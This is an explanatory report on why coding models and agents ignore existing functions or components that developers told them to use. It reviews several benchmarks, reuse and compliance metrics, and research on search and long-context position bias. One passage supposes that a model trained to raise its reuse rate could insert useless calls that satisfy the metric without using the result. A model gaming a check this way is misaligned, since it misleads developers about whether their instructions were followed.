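# When code-writing AI ignores the existing components it was told to use

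## What it means to ignore a specified component

A software project may have one function that prints prices and one button that every page shares, and its maintainers expect new code to use them. Language models that write code sometimes write their own version or use something similar instead, even when a developer has asked for the existing code. A *component* is an existing piece of code meant for use by other code, such as a function, class, library or interface element. It becomes a *specified component* when the request, or a file of standing instructions, tells the model to use it. When we say a model *ignored* the component, we are describing the code it produced, without implying a motive.

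Suppose a billing program stores money as whole cents and has one function for printing it:

```python
# billing/money.py
def format_currency(cents):
    return f"${cents / 100:,.2f}"
```

A developer asks a model for a function `invoice_line`, which should return an item's name and price, and adds: "Use `format_currency` from `billing/money.py` for the price." The model writes:

```python
# billing/invoice.py
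def invoice_line(name, cents):
    price = "${:,.2f}".format(cents / 100)
    return f"{name}: {price}"
```

The developer's test calls `invoice_line("Desk lamp", 123450)` and expects `Desk lamp: $1,234.50`. It passes. But the new code contains no call to `format_currency`. It is a *re-implementation*, meaning new code that repeats the logic of an existing component instead of calling it. The developer had asked for this:

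```python
from billing.money import format_currency

def invoice_line(name, cents):
    return f"{name}: {format_currency(cents)}"
```

For the moment the two versions behave identically. Some months later a customer complains that a five-dollar refund shows up as `$-5.00`, and the developer corrects the shared function:

```python
def format_currency(cents):
    sign = "-" if cents < 0 else ""
    return f"{sign}${abs(cents) / 100:,.2f}"
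```

Every page that calls the specified component now prints `-$5.00`. Invoices still print `$-5.00`, and the test for `invoice_line` still passes because it only uses a positive amount.

### What a test can and cannot detect

An ordinary test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value, regardless of how the code produced that output. Such tests can distinguish a copy from the original component only if the two give different outputs on an input that the tests try. Even then, the failure will look like a formatting bug, and the developer may never notice that the model disregarded an instruction.

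More tests help up to a point. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) presents a benchmark of 355 Python problems whose prompts contain existing code that the solution should use. The researchers generated about 99 tests per problem, which together ran 96 percent of the lines on average. The extra tests exposed wrong solutions that a smaller set had missed. The researchers also inspected several solutions and found that most followed the written description but did not fully use the supplied code, so they missed unusual cases that the developer had provided for.

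Yet re-implementations also passed these tests. In one problem, the model must write a function, `maybe_future`, that wraps a value in a Future, an object that stands for a result still to come. The prompt contains a helper, `_create_future`, which makes a new Future and clears unneeded entries from its debugging record. Two models, one trained to follow instructions, created the Future directly instead of calling the helper, which left out the clearing, and both solutions passed.

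A developer could write a test that replaces `format_currency` with a dummy and checks that `invoice_line` calls it. Unlike a test of output, this test checks how the code works inside.

### How a model comes to write the code

A language model writes code the same way it writes any other text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The software turns the prompt into tokens, numbers that stand for fragments of text. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and the software turns them back into text. Each token depends on the text before it, including what the model has just written. In the invoice example, the model could follow `price =` with `format_currency(cents)` or with a new formatting expression. An earlier instruction to call the function makes the call more probable, but no separate step during generation checks the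 output against the instruction.

A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, files and tools; Claude Code and OpenCode are examples. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool, for instance to open a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model sends a final message. A *session* is one continuous run of an agent on a task.

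Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text in its prompt. That text includes the code of `format_currency` only if the developer pasted it in or the agent opened the file. Otherwise, the agent has to search for it. The eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined search code by literal text, file-name patterns and parsing, and none searches by similarity of meaning. An agent that searches `billing/money.py` for the word "price" will therefore find nothing, although the file contains the function it needs.

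The prompt and the output together must also fit within the model's *context window*, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. When a long conversation approaches this limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent what has happened so far, as Bolin describes. Most of the other harnesses do something similar. An instruction from the start of the session may then remain only in summarized form.

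### Four ways to specify a component

The developer in the example named the function in the request, which is the plainest way to specify a component but not the only one. Studies of this failure differ in how the model learns of the component, and there are four situations to distinguish:

- **Named in the request.** "Use `format_currency` for the price."
- **Listed as available.** "The project provides these functions: `format_currency(cents)`, …"
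- **Required by a standing rule.** A file of project instructions contains the line "Format all money with `format_currency`."
- **Merely present.** The function sits in `billing/money.py` and nobody mentions it.

A model that overlooks a component merely present in the project has not disobeyed an instruction, because none was given. It may have shown poor initiative or searched badly, and a good human programmer would perhaps have looked harder. The other three situations do involve an instruction, though its strength varies a good deal.

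*TaoD2C-Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both a strong and a weaker form of specification on the same material. The benchmark asks models to turn designs for commercial web pages into working code, using a given library of interface components. In the weaker form, the model receives the design and the library's documentation, with an instruction to use the library's components wherever it recognises them, so it must work out which component fits where. In the stronger form, it also receives annotations by experienced engineers that state exactly which component each part of the page requires, so it has no components left to choose.

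A list of existing components can be an even weaker instruction. One prompt format used by Hai and colleagues states that the code provided "includes necessary dependencies" for the function the model must write. Their plainer format, shown for `maybe_future`, only places the existing code above the function to be completed and leaves the model to infer that it should use that code. Such a prompt is barely an instruction, so its results are weaker evidence that a model ignored one.

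The fourth situation needs the most care because it can occur in the same experiment as one of the others. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents chains of five programming tasks in real Python projects. From the second task on, the standard prompt lists the functions that the agent itself wrote earlier in the chain and encourages the agent to reuse them. The researchers deliberately left out the names of the project's own functions, which a good solution would also call, because an agent can find a named function with a simple text search. Every prompt also includes a general request to find existing modules and reuse them "where it makes sense", but this request does not identify any component.

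Ma and colleagues report the two groups of functions separately, and anyone citing them should too. Their results for the agent's own, listed functions are evidence of whether agents follow an instruction, though a mild one, since the agent is only encouraged to use them. Their results for the project's unnamed functions concern whether agents reuse code on their own initiative. An agent may leave an unnamed function unused because it never found it, so the omission doesn't show what the agent would have done if told to use it.

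### How a standing rule reaches the model

Developers usually put standing rules in a *context file*, a text file of project instructions with a name such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. The rules apply to every task in a session, so developers don't have to repeat them. The harness adds the file's text to the prompt, which gives the file no special power over the model. Codex gathers such instructions from several places and inserts them ahead of the developer's request. Anthropic says its Claude Code delivers them as a user message directly after the system prompt, which contains the harness's own opening instructions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and refers developers who need to block an action outright to a mechanism that runs outside the model.

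The instruction file may also fail to load. By default, Claude Code reads `AGENTS.md` only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md` or `CLAUDE.local.md`. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a developer who adds a private `CLAUDE.local.md` to a project therefore silently switches off the shared `AGENTS.md`. Files in subfolders load only when the agent reads something in the same subfolder. Other harnesses have different rules. Hermes, one of the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues examined, blocks a context file entirely if its text resembles an attempt to hijack the model. A developer whose agent breaks a standing rule should therefore check whether the rule was in the prompt.

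Coding agents can break a rule even when it is in a correctly named file at the top level of the project. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the context files of 86 programming tasks and counted a session as compliant only if every function the agent wrote or changed followed it. With the most direct wording, the compliance rate was 78 percent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and below 7 percent for two openly available models in another harness. Because the rule asked for a marker comment in each function and did not involve components, the experiment is good evidence that agents break standing rules but only indirect evidence about a rule such as "format all money with `format_currency`".

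### Forms of the failure

Re-implementation is the most studied form. In one of the task chains of Ma and colleagues, an agent wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups. The next task's prompt listed that function. The agent read the function in full, then wrote the same logic again instead of importing the function. Its solution was 262 lines long, compared with 68 for the reference solution, and passed all ten tests.

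How similar code must be to count as a re-implementation is partly a matter of convention. These researchers count new code as a re-implementation when it does not call the component but does call at least 80 percent of the functions the component calls, excluding Python built-ins. They apply this rule only to components that call three or more such functions. `format_currency` calls none, so they would not count the copy in `invoice_line`, and small helpers like it are presumably common.

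A model can also substitute a different component. Babel, a public Python library for formatting dates and money, has its own `format_currency` function, and a model might import that one instead of the project's. This duplicates no logic, but the invoices will not reflect changes to the project's version. The closest evidence on substitution comes from Shi and colleagues, who show a generated page that closely resembles the design but contains the wrong type of component. Their scores do not distinguish choosing another component from the library from building a lookalike by hand, because both count as a missing component.

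Then there is redefinition under the same name. The model writes a new function in `billing/invoice.py`, gives it the name `format_currency`, and calls it:

```python
def format_currency(cents):
    return "${:,.2f}".format(cents / 100)

def invoice_line(name, cents):
    return f"{name}: {format_currency(cents)}"
```

Python runs the local function, so the one in `billing/money.py` goes unused. A reviewer who searches the file for the name will still find a call and may well be satisfied. Ma and colleagues rightly do not count such a call as reuse.

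Finally, a model can call the right component incorrectly. If it passes dollars to `format_currency` when the function expects cents, a five-dollar item appears on the invoice as `$0.05`. The model has technically followed the instruction, so a count of calls would record a success, but a test would catch the error immediately. Hai and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's solutions used about 75 percent of the components provided, but only 30 percent of its solutions passed the tests. They conclude that the model often calls components incorrectly. That may be true, but the two figures alone do not establish it, because a solution can fail for reasons unrelated to the call. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the choice of component separately from its settings, such as the size of a button, and scoring the settings only when the choice was right.

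Inventing a component that does not exist is a different error from ignoring one that does, although complaints about coding assistants often conflate the two. Suppose the model writes `from billing.money import format_price`, but the project has no such function. Python stops with an error when it reaches that line. Here the model attempted to use shared code, but the function was not there, whereas a model that ignores `format_currency` fails to use an existing function that the developer pointed out.

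## How the failure is measured

A *pass rate* is the share of test cases that the generated code passes. Many benchmarks report a stricter version, the share of solutions that pass every test for their problem. On both measures, code that re-implements the specified component correctly scores the same as code that calls it.

Models with similar pass rates can differ in how much they use the existing components they are given. Hai and colleagues tested 18 models on RepoExec, their benchmark of 355 Python problems. GPT-4o solved 37 percent of the problems and CodeLlama-13b-Python, a small open model, solved 39 percent. But GPT-4o's solutions used 81 percent of the existing components in the prompts, while CodeLlama's used only 62 percent.

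The `maybe_future` problem is a small example of this. Its reference solution calls two helpers, `_create_future` and `is_future`. Of the two passing solutions that left out `_create_future`, one called `is_future` and the other called neither helper, yet both count equally toward the pass rate.

Comparing the generated text with a reference solution doesn't help much either. Hai and colleagues tried several similarity scores. The best, CodeBLEU, had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of solutions that passed, yet correct and incorrect solutions often had similar scores. Such scores would probably be worse at measuring reuse, because the re-implementation in the invoice example differs from the requested code mainly by one expression and an import line.

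### Counting the components that a solution uses

Measuring the failure directly requires inspecting the code. The *reuse rate* is the share of the components new code should use that it does call. RepoExec has an early version of this measure. Its full prompts contain the code of every project component that the reference solution uses directly, so the model doesn't have to search for anything.

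To build these prompts, Hai and colleagues wrote a tool that parses the reference solution, lists the functions, classes and variables that it takes from the project, and finds where the project defines each one. They call these components dependencies, and they score a solution by its *Dependency Invocation Rate* (DIR):

```
DIR = |G ∩ S| / |S|
```

Here S is the set of supplied components and G is the set of identifiers (the names of functions, variables and so on) in the model's output. The vertical bars give the size of a set, and ∩ gives the members two sets share. A solution that contains the names of three of the four supplied components scores 0.75.

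GPT-4o's reuse rate was 81.43 percent with the plain prompt format, which only shows the existing code, and 68.15 percent with an instruction-style prompt, which asks for the function in words. Its pass rate barely changed, from 37.14 to 38.00 percent. Of the nine models tested with both kinds of prompt, six reused less with the instruction-style prompt and three reused more. The reason is unclear. One of the two instruction-style wordings mentions that the code includes necessary dependencies and the other does not, but the published results don't separate them. Because the reuse rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, comparing two models means little unless both received the same prompt.

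Hai and colleagues' results give mixed support to their conclusion that instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, use supplied components more than pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text. With the plain prompt, the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral scored 59.83 percent and the pretrained version 55.90, which fits the conclusion. But CodeLlama-13b-Instruct scored 57.09 percent, below the 62.26 of CodeLlama-13b-Python, which they class as pretrained.

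They also cite a five-point lead for WizardCoder, an instruction-tuned model, over CodeLlama-13b-Python, which is the same size. But they compare WizardCoder's score on the instruction-style prompt with CodeLlama's on the plain one, so the prompt could have produced the difference. When both models use the plain prompt, WizardCoder leads by 0.64 points. Instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 do have the highest scores, but DeepSeek-V3 is many times larger than any pretrained model in the comparison, so its size may explain its score as well as its training does. All 18 models are old by now, and the figures are more useful for showing how the metric behaves than for choosing an assistant.

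A model can also score low without re-implementing anything. In one variant of the prompt, the researchers deleted the bodies of the supplied functions and left only their first lines and descriptions. The score of one pretrained model, StarCoder2, fell from 60.57 to 39.28 percent. More than 31 percent of its outputs in that variant were empty functions, apparently because it imitated the bodiless functions in the prompt. Empty functions lower the reuse rate because they use none of the supplied components.

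### Names and real calls

Hai and colleagues describe their metric as the percentage of supplied components that the code *invokes*, but the formula counts names. The difference shows up when a model redefines a component. One RepoExec problem asks for `camel_case_to_snake`, a function that turns a name such as `ThisIsText` into `this_is_text`. The prompt supplies four components:

- `is_string`, which checks that a value is text
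- `is_camel_case`, which checks that the text is in the expected style
- `InvalidInputError`, an error to raise when the input is not text
- `CAMEL_CASE_REPLACE_RE`, a search pattern that finds where to insert the underscores

Suppose that a model writes this:

```python
def is_camel_case(text):
    return (text.isalnum() and not text[0].isdigit()
            and text != text.lower() and text != text.upper())

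def camel_case_to_snake(input_string, separator="_"):
    if not is_string(input_string):
        raise InvalidInputError(input_string)
    if not is_camel_case(input_string):
        return input_string
    return re.sub(r"([a-z]|[A-Z]+)(?=[A-Z])",
                  r"\1" + separator, input_string).lower()
```

The code calls `is_string` and `InvalidInputError` from the project, but it redefines `is_camel_case` and copies the search pattern instead of using `CAMEL_CASE_REPLACE_RE`. Three of the four names appear in the output, so counting identifiers gives a score of 0.75. Counting real calls gives 0.5, because the code uses only two of the supplied components. The redefinition also changes the code's behavior. The project's `is_camel_case` accepts only unaccented letters and digits, while the new one also accepts accented letters, so `CaféMenu` becomes `cafémenu` when the project's version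 would leave it unchanged.

Counting real calls takes a *syntax tree*, a structured representation of source code from which a program can read definitions and calls. A checker could work as follows:

1. Parse the generated file into a syntax tree.
2. List every name that the file imports or defines.
3. For each call, look up which definition the name refers to at that point.
4. Count a component only if a call leads to the project's own definition of it.

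In the example, the third step traces the `is_camel_case` call to the definition a few lines above it, so the checker gives no credit. The same lookup handles renaming. If a model imports `format_currency` as `fmt` and calls `fmt(cents)`, a checker that follows the import will find this use, which a search for calls named `format_currency` would miss.

Counting only function calls misses some of the ways Python code can use a component. The expression `map(format_currency, prices)` applies the function to a whole list of prices, but `format_currency` appears in the syntax tree as an argument, not as the function being called. Code can also refer to a variable like `CAMEL_CASE_REPLACE_RE` without calling it. A careful checker therefore has to count several kinds of reference, and researchers should say which kinds they count.

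### Dead calls and other good solutions

A call to the right component can also be useless:

```python
def invoice_line(name, cents):
    format_currency(cents)
    price = "${:,.2f}".format(cents / 100)
    return f"{name}: {price}"
```

This function calls `format_currency`, throws the result away and formats the price itself. The syntax tree contains a call to the project's function, so the reuse rate is 1. Recording which functions run during the tests would catch a call in a branch the program never reaches, but not this one, because it does run. A developer could catch it by temporarily changing `format_currency` to return the word `TEST` and running `invoice_line` again. If the output still shows a price, the invoice does not depend on the shared function.

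Useless calls are probably rare in ordinary use. They would become more likely if a developer trained a model to raise its reuse rate, since useless and useful calls count equally toward that rate.

Choosing the denominator of a reuse rate is harder, because a task may have more than one good solution. RepoExec takes its list of components from a single reference solution, written by the project's developers. Suppose the billing program also had a function `price_row(name, cents)`, which prints a name and a price and itself calls `format_currency`. A model that wrote `return price_row(name, cents)` would reuse more of the project's code than the reference solution does, but it would score zero if S contained only `format_currency`. Hai and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only the components a function uses directly.

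Whether leaving out a component counts as a failure depends on how the prompt specifies it. If a developer writes "Use `format_currency` for the price", the instruction determines what belongs in the denominator, and a solution that doesn't use the function even indirectly has clearly failed. If the component merely appears in the prompt, as in RepoExec's plain format, there may be a decent reason to leave it out. A RepoExec score below 100 percent therefore mixes ignored components with legitimate alternatives in unknown proportions. A reviewer would have to read a sample of the low-scoring solutions to tell them apart.

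### Benchmarks of coding instructions

Besides asking models to use a particular component, developers ask for short lines, certain error messages or a certain algorithm. Several benchmarks measure whether models follow such instructions in general, usually with a *compliance rate*, the share of cases in which the model followed an instruction. These benchmarks are much larger than any that cover components alone, but few of their instructions concern existing code, and hardly any concern code from the developer's own project.

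*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first titled *Vibe Checker*, tested 31 models on 30 kinds of instruction that a program can check. It added five instructions to each of about 2,200 existing programming problems, and Claude 4 Opus chose instructions that suited the problem and didn't contradict each other. For 27 of the 30 kinds, the check runs Ruff, a *linter*, which is a program that finds rule violations in source code without running it. No person or language model judges the code, so the same code always gets the same result.

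Only two of the 30 kinds of instruction concern libraries. One of them tells the model to handle files with Python's built-in `pathlib` module instead of several older functions. Seven leading models followed the library instructions between 97.6 and 100 percent of the time, but this is thin evidence that models will use a specified component. Library instructions made up only 2.2 percent of the total on the set of practical tasks, or roughly 125 cases, and almost none on the set of contest problems. Models have also presumably seen `pathlib` many times in training, unlike a function that exists only in one company's billing program. Finally, the check passes any code that doesn't contain the older functions, even if it never calls `pathlib` or handles a file.

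In the main result of Zhong and colleagues, the best model on the practical tasks, Claude 4 Opus, followed 85.6 percent of individual instructions when the prompt gave all five together, but followed all five on only 46.75 percent of tasks. The added instructions did not change what the code should do, yet across all the models the share of problems solved fell by about 6 percent of its previous level on the practical tasks and by nearly 7 percent on the contest problems. The researchers also compared their scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A combination of pass rate and compliance predicted the ratings for code better than either one alone, so people seem to care about more than whether the code works.

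*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MultiCodeIF, a benchmark whose instructions come closer to the subject of this report. It has 2,021 tasks, written by GPT-4-Turbo, in 14 programming languages, with 27 types of instruction. Several types tell the model to use existing code, such as a given function (`string.len()`), library (pandas) or framework (Flask). Another type, called code context, shows the model a piece of code and tells it to use the method in that code. That method is very nearly a specified component like the one in the invoice example.

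In the code context category, GPT-4o complied in 81.7 percent of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 78.3 percent and the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, in 60 percent. This was among the easiest categories for most models. On requirements about data structures, no model exceeded 56 percent. So in 2025, good models usually used a method when the prompt included it and told them to use it, but failing about one time in five is still a lot for such a simple request.

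These figures depend on GPT-4-Turbo, which both wrote the tasks and judged compliance for this category. Using it as the judge is a strange choice, because a program can often check from a syntax tree whether new code calls a given method. Duan and colleagues used fixed rules for the types that ask for a function or a library. However, they report those types only as part of a broader category that also includes the choice of programming language and its version, so readers can't tell from the category's score how often a model ignored a function that the instruction named.

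*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) puts more instructions into each task, with about seven requirements for each of its 1,000 Python tasks. The requirements fall into 13 categories, one of which is the use of libraries, with examples such as "Use the collections module to count character frequencies." The paper's examples name public libraries and never a function from the developer's own project. GPT-4o-mini generated many of the requirements and judged whether each solution met them. Two professional developers checked a sample of these verdicts, and their agreement with the model was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

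GPT-4o met 92.4 percent of the requirements on average and met every requirement on 65.6 percent of tasks. The best of the 14 models, o3-mini, met 96.7 percent of the requirements on average and every requirement on 84.0 percent of tasks. The paper's summary gives a range of 39 to 66 percent for full compliance among strong models, which excludes o3-mini's score.

Gunnu and colleagues also measured how often solutions met every requirement and were fully correct, which was 47.9 percent of the time for GPT-4o. On nearly 18 percent of tasks, GPT-4o met every requirement but its code was not fully correct. This is the reverse of the invoice example, where the code worked but the model had disregarded the instruction. The 47.9 percent figure is less certain than the compliance figures because GPT-4o-mini judged correctness by reading the code, without running tests, and its reported agreement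 with the developers covers only its verdicts on requirements.

### Scoring a whole session

SWE-IF, MultiCodeIF and CIFE judge code that a model writes in reply to a prompt, while *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents over whole sessions. The study ran eight models, most of them current in late 2025, on 217 tasks in three harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. The instructions in a task can come from the developer's request, a context file, the harness's opening instructions or tool descriptions, among other places. Each task has a checklist of yes-or-no items, with an average of 32.7 items per task and 7,098 in all.

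To produce the checklists, the researchers ran a separate agent based on GPT-5.1 on each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then proposed items from the records of those sessions, and people reviewed the result. Three language models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) scored each item using the record of the tested agent's session, including its tool requests, and the researchers averaged the three scores. Because this record covers more than the final code, the models can detect when the agent broke a rule along the way, for instance by running a command that the context file forbids.

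Claude Opus 4.5 did best, satisfying 85.64 percent of the items on an average task but every applicable item on only 28.11 percent of tasks. The other seven models satisfied between about 80 and 84 percent of the items on average, and every applicable item on 9.66 to 18.15 percent of tasks. An item could well concern an existing component if a context file required its use. But the main results group items by the source of the instruction rather than its content, so they don't show how often an agent ignored a specified component.

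Ding and colleagues removed contradictory instructions from these tasks, so that an agent could not break one rule by obeying another. They tested contradictions in a separate set of 32 tasks. When the developer's request conflicted with the project's documentation, every model followed the request more often, in 67 to 96 percent of cases. If a developer requires a component in a context file and then asks for something incompatible, the model will probably follow the request, although only some of the 32 tasks tested this conflict.

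Scores also varied by harness. Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied every checklist item on 20 percent of tasks in Kilo, 28 percent in Claude Code and 40 percent in Droid. The gap may come from the harness or from the different tasks and checklists in each group.

### Following one instruction and following them all

All four of these benchmarks report two kinds of score, and the gap between them comes mostly from multiplying probabilities. Suppose that a model follows each instruction 90 percent of the time and that its failures are *independent*, meaning that breaking one instruction doesn't change its chance of breaking another. Its chance of following every instruction is then 81 percent for two instructions (0.9 × 0.9), 59 percent for five, about 35 percent for ten (0.9¹⁰), and 3 percent for 33, which is close to the average length of a checklist in OctoBench.

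Real failures may not be independent. If the model broke all ten instructions on the same 10 percent of tasks and none on the rest, it would follow all ten on 90 percent of tasks. If it broke exactly one instruction on every task, and broke each instruction equally often, it would still follow each one on 90 percent of tasks but would never follow all ten on the same task. A model with a per-instruction score of 90 percent can therefore have an all-instructions score anywhere from 0 to 90 percent, so a benchmark has to measure both.

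The published figures allow a comparison between what independence would predict and what happened:

| Benchmark | Model | Instructions per task | Followed, per instruction | All followed, if independent | All followed, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-IF, Zhong and colleagues | Claude 4 Opus | 5 | 85.6% | 46% | 46.8% |
| MultiCodeIF, Duan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4 | 42.4% | 3% | 18.8% |
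| CIFE, Gunnu and colleagues | GPT-4o | about 7 | 92.4% | 58% | 65.6% |
| OctoBench, Ding and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 33 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 28.1% |

In SWE-IF, the prediction is almost exact. Its instructions concern unrelated matters such as line length and comment format, and a model that gets one wrong seems about as likely as before to get the next one right. Modest error rates that compound over five instructions are therefore enough to explain the drop from 85.6 to 46.8 percent, without assuming that the model becomes overwhelmed by handling them all at once.

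The MultiCodeIF figures come only from tasks about data structures. The paper's summary presents a fall from 54.5 percent with one instruction to 18.8 percent with several as a general result, but it is GPT-4o's result on this one category. The instructions all constrain the same data structure, so a model naturally tends to satisfy or fail them together, and the observed figure is about six times the prediction.

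OctoBench's results depart furthest from independence, partly because some checklist items apply only under certain conditions. The judges skip these items when the conditions don't arise, so the real number of items per task is lower than 33. But even if only 16 items applied and failures were independent, 8 percent of sessions would be perfect, compared with the 28 percent Claude Opus 4.5 achieved. Its failures must therefore cluster, with no violations in some tasks and several in others.

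CIFE and OctoBench both report a score abbreviated CSR, but they define it differently. Gunnu and colleagues use it in CIFE for the share of tasks on which a model met every requirement, while Ding and colleagues use it in OctoBench for the average share of individual items that a model satisfied. The 84.0 percent for o3-mini in CIFE is therefore much harder to achieve than the 85.64 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in OctoBench.

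Which score matters depends on the question. A developer who asks for one component wants to know how often models follow that instruction, and an average over rules about line length, comments and tools is a poor guide to that. When a change involves all ten shared components that a context file requires, the maintainer may care more about the all-instructions score, because re-implementing even one of them is enough for the maintainer to send the change back.

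All-instructions scores also magnify judging errors. A judge that wrongly failed only 1 percent of items, independently of one another, would deny a flawless agent a perfect score on 28 percent of tasks with 33 items each. Flawed checklist items can have the same effect. Ding and colleagues had people audit a sample of their items and found that more than 95 percent were objective and decidable from the evidence. But if nearly 5 percent were flawed, a typical checklist would contain one or two bad items, and one can be enough to prevent a perfect score. Results also varied with the judge. Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed 12 percent of tasks perfectly according to GPT-5.1, but 8 percent according to Gemini 3 Pro.

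## The view that models lose sight of the component

On this view, a model that leaves out `format_currency` usually does so because the function isn't plainly in view when it writes the code, and it would have called the function otherwise. A large project contains thousands of functions, and an agent that has to print a price sees only the files it opens. If it never opens `billing/money.py`, it may not know the function exists, and writing a new formatting expression is reasonable. Even if it did read that file, or a rule about it in a context file, thousands of lines of other code, test output and error messages may have entered the prompt since.

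The explanation is attractive because it doesn't assume that models prefer writing new code. It also clearly predicts that models should use a component reliably once someone shows it to them at the right time. It relies on two mechanisms, incomplete search of the project and uneven use of long inputs.

### Incomplete search

*ContextBench* (2026) measures how much of the relevant code an agent opens. For 1,136 reported problems from 66 projects, experienced developers started from the accepted fix and marked the code a programmer would need to see. Software then recorded which code the agents opened. In a simple harness that offers only shell commands, agents opened on average 64.5 percent of the relevant functions and classes with GPT-5, 63.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 47.8 percent with Devstral 2 and 39.3 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

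Figures like these imply an upper limit on reuse. An agent that finds 63 percent of the functions it should call can reuse at most 63 percent of them. If it uses nine in ten of those it finds, its reuse rate is about 57 percent. This calculation is only an illustration, because the marked code includes code the agent must understand or edit, not just functions it could call. The models also date from 2025, and the tasks were bug fixes without any instruction to reuse code.

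More elaborate search tools did not clearly help. When GPT-5 ran in five systems, the simple harness did about as well as Prometheus, which searches a graph of the project. The simple harness did much better than Agentless, which selects code partly by similarity of meaning and found 32.8 percent of the relevant functions and classes.

The code an agent needs often doesn't resemble the request, which makes it hard to search for. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) therefore defines a relevant file as one the agent needs next, such as another file affected by a change it is about to make. In a small pilot with 45 samples, a retrieval system's suggestions gave agents a better start than random files did, but the correct files gave them a much better start still. Search can also get worse as a project goes on. In the task chains of Ma and colleagues, agents read 83.6 percent of the relevant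 project code in the first task and only 35.4 percent in the fifth.

Agents do miss a lot of relevant code, but incomplete search mainly explains failures with components that are present in the project but not mentioned, or that a developer describes vaguely ("use our existing price formatter"). A developer who writes "Use `format_currency` from `billing/money.py`" has already found the component for the model. Even if a standing rule gives only the function's name, one text search will find it. On this view, the other mechanism must therefore be the main reason a model ignores a component specified by name.

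### Uneven use of long inputs

The best-known evidence that models use long inputs unevenly comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study. Models answered questions using a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. They did best when that document was at the start or end of the input and worse when it was in the middle. Developers still cite this result as a reason to put important rules at the top or bottom of a context file.

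*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. It derives a bias towards both ends of the input from the structure of the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. The last tokens have a direct route to the output, the earliest keep some influence through the many tokens that follow them, and those in the middle have neither advantage. In a small model with half a billion parameters, the dip in influence in the middle was present from the start and deepened over the first 100 training steps. The paper calls the effect a structural inevitability, but 100 steps is a tiny part of a model's training, so tests on finished models are better evidence about coding assistants.

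In those tests, the original effect has nearly disappeared from large models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2023 design with 20 documents per question and the answer in one of five positions. In English, GPT-5.2's best and worst positions differed by 2.1 percentage points and DeepSeek-V4's by 2.7. With 500 questions per language, chance could produce gaps of this size. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 6.8 points. But DeepSeek-V4's gap rose to 6.2 points in Arabic. The models produced these results without extended reasoning, and the researchers conclude that models that reason at length before answering are almost immune.

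Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, found much larger effects with a different design. They placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long input and filled the rest with other text. When the filler consisted of similar problems without answers, four recent models scored 16 to 56 points lower with the problem in the middle, even though three of them had reasoning switched on. At about 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 100 to 68 percent. It recovered to 96 percent when they added a second copy of the problem at the end.

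The size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of filler. When the filler was similar problems with worked solutions, three of the four recent models stayed within 6 points of their usual accuracy even at 64,000 tokens. In an earlier set of five models, 76 percent of the wrong answers given when the target problem was in the middle of the input matched the answer to a filler problem, so the models had often solved the wrong problem. Part of the drop may also occur because an input full of unanswered questions leaves some doubt about which one to answer. These figures are rough because each condition had only 50 problems.

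The two designs also differ in that Li and colleagues moved the information and kept the question at the end, while Zhang and colleagues moved the question. A long coding session partly resembles the second design, because everything the agent reads after the developer's request pushes that request further from the end of the prompt. Codebases are also full of near-duplicates, and a model could well confuse `format_currency` with `format_price`, `format_amount` or `format_total`, though none of these experiments tested that.

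Retrieving one fact is also easier than changing code, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. A model may find a single fact in 128,000 tokens and still fail at a much shorter length when a change depends on how several files fit together. *SciCoQA* (2026), which tests whether models can find discrepancies between scientific papers and their code, reports that they miss more as the input grows. It attributes this to difficulty with long inputs because truncation explains little of it. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models answering questions about long code remain sensitive to position. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* had reported that 18 models became less reliable on longer inputs even in simple tasks. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the later studies of code found similar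 problems.

Models may ignore components because they use long inputs unevenly. This explanation is plausible mainly for long sessions with a lot of similar code. It's a poor explanation when a strong model ignores a clearly named function in a short prompt.

### Supplying the missing code

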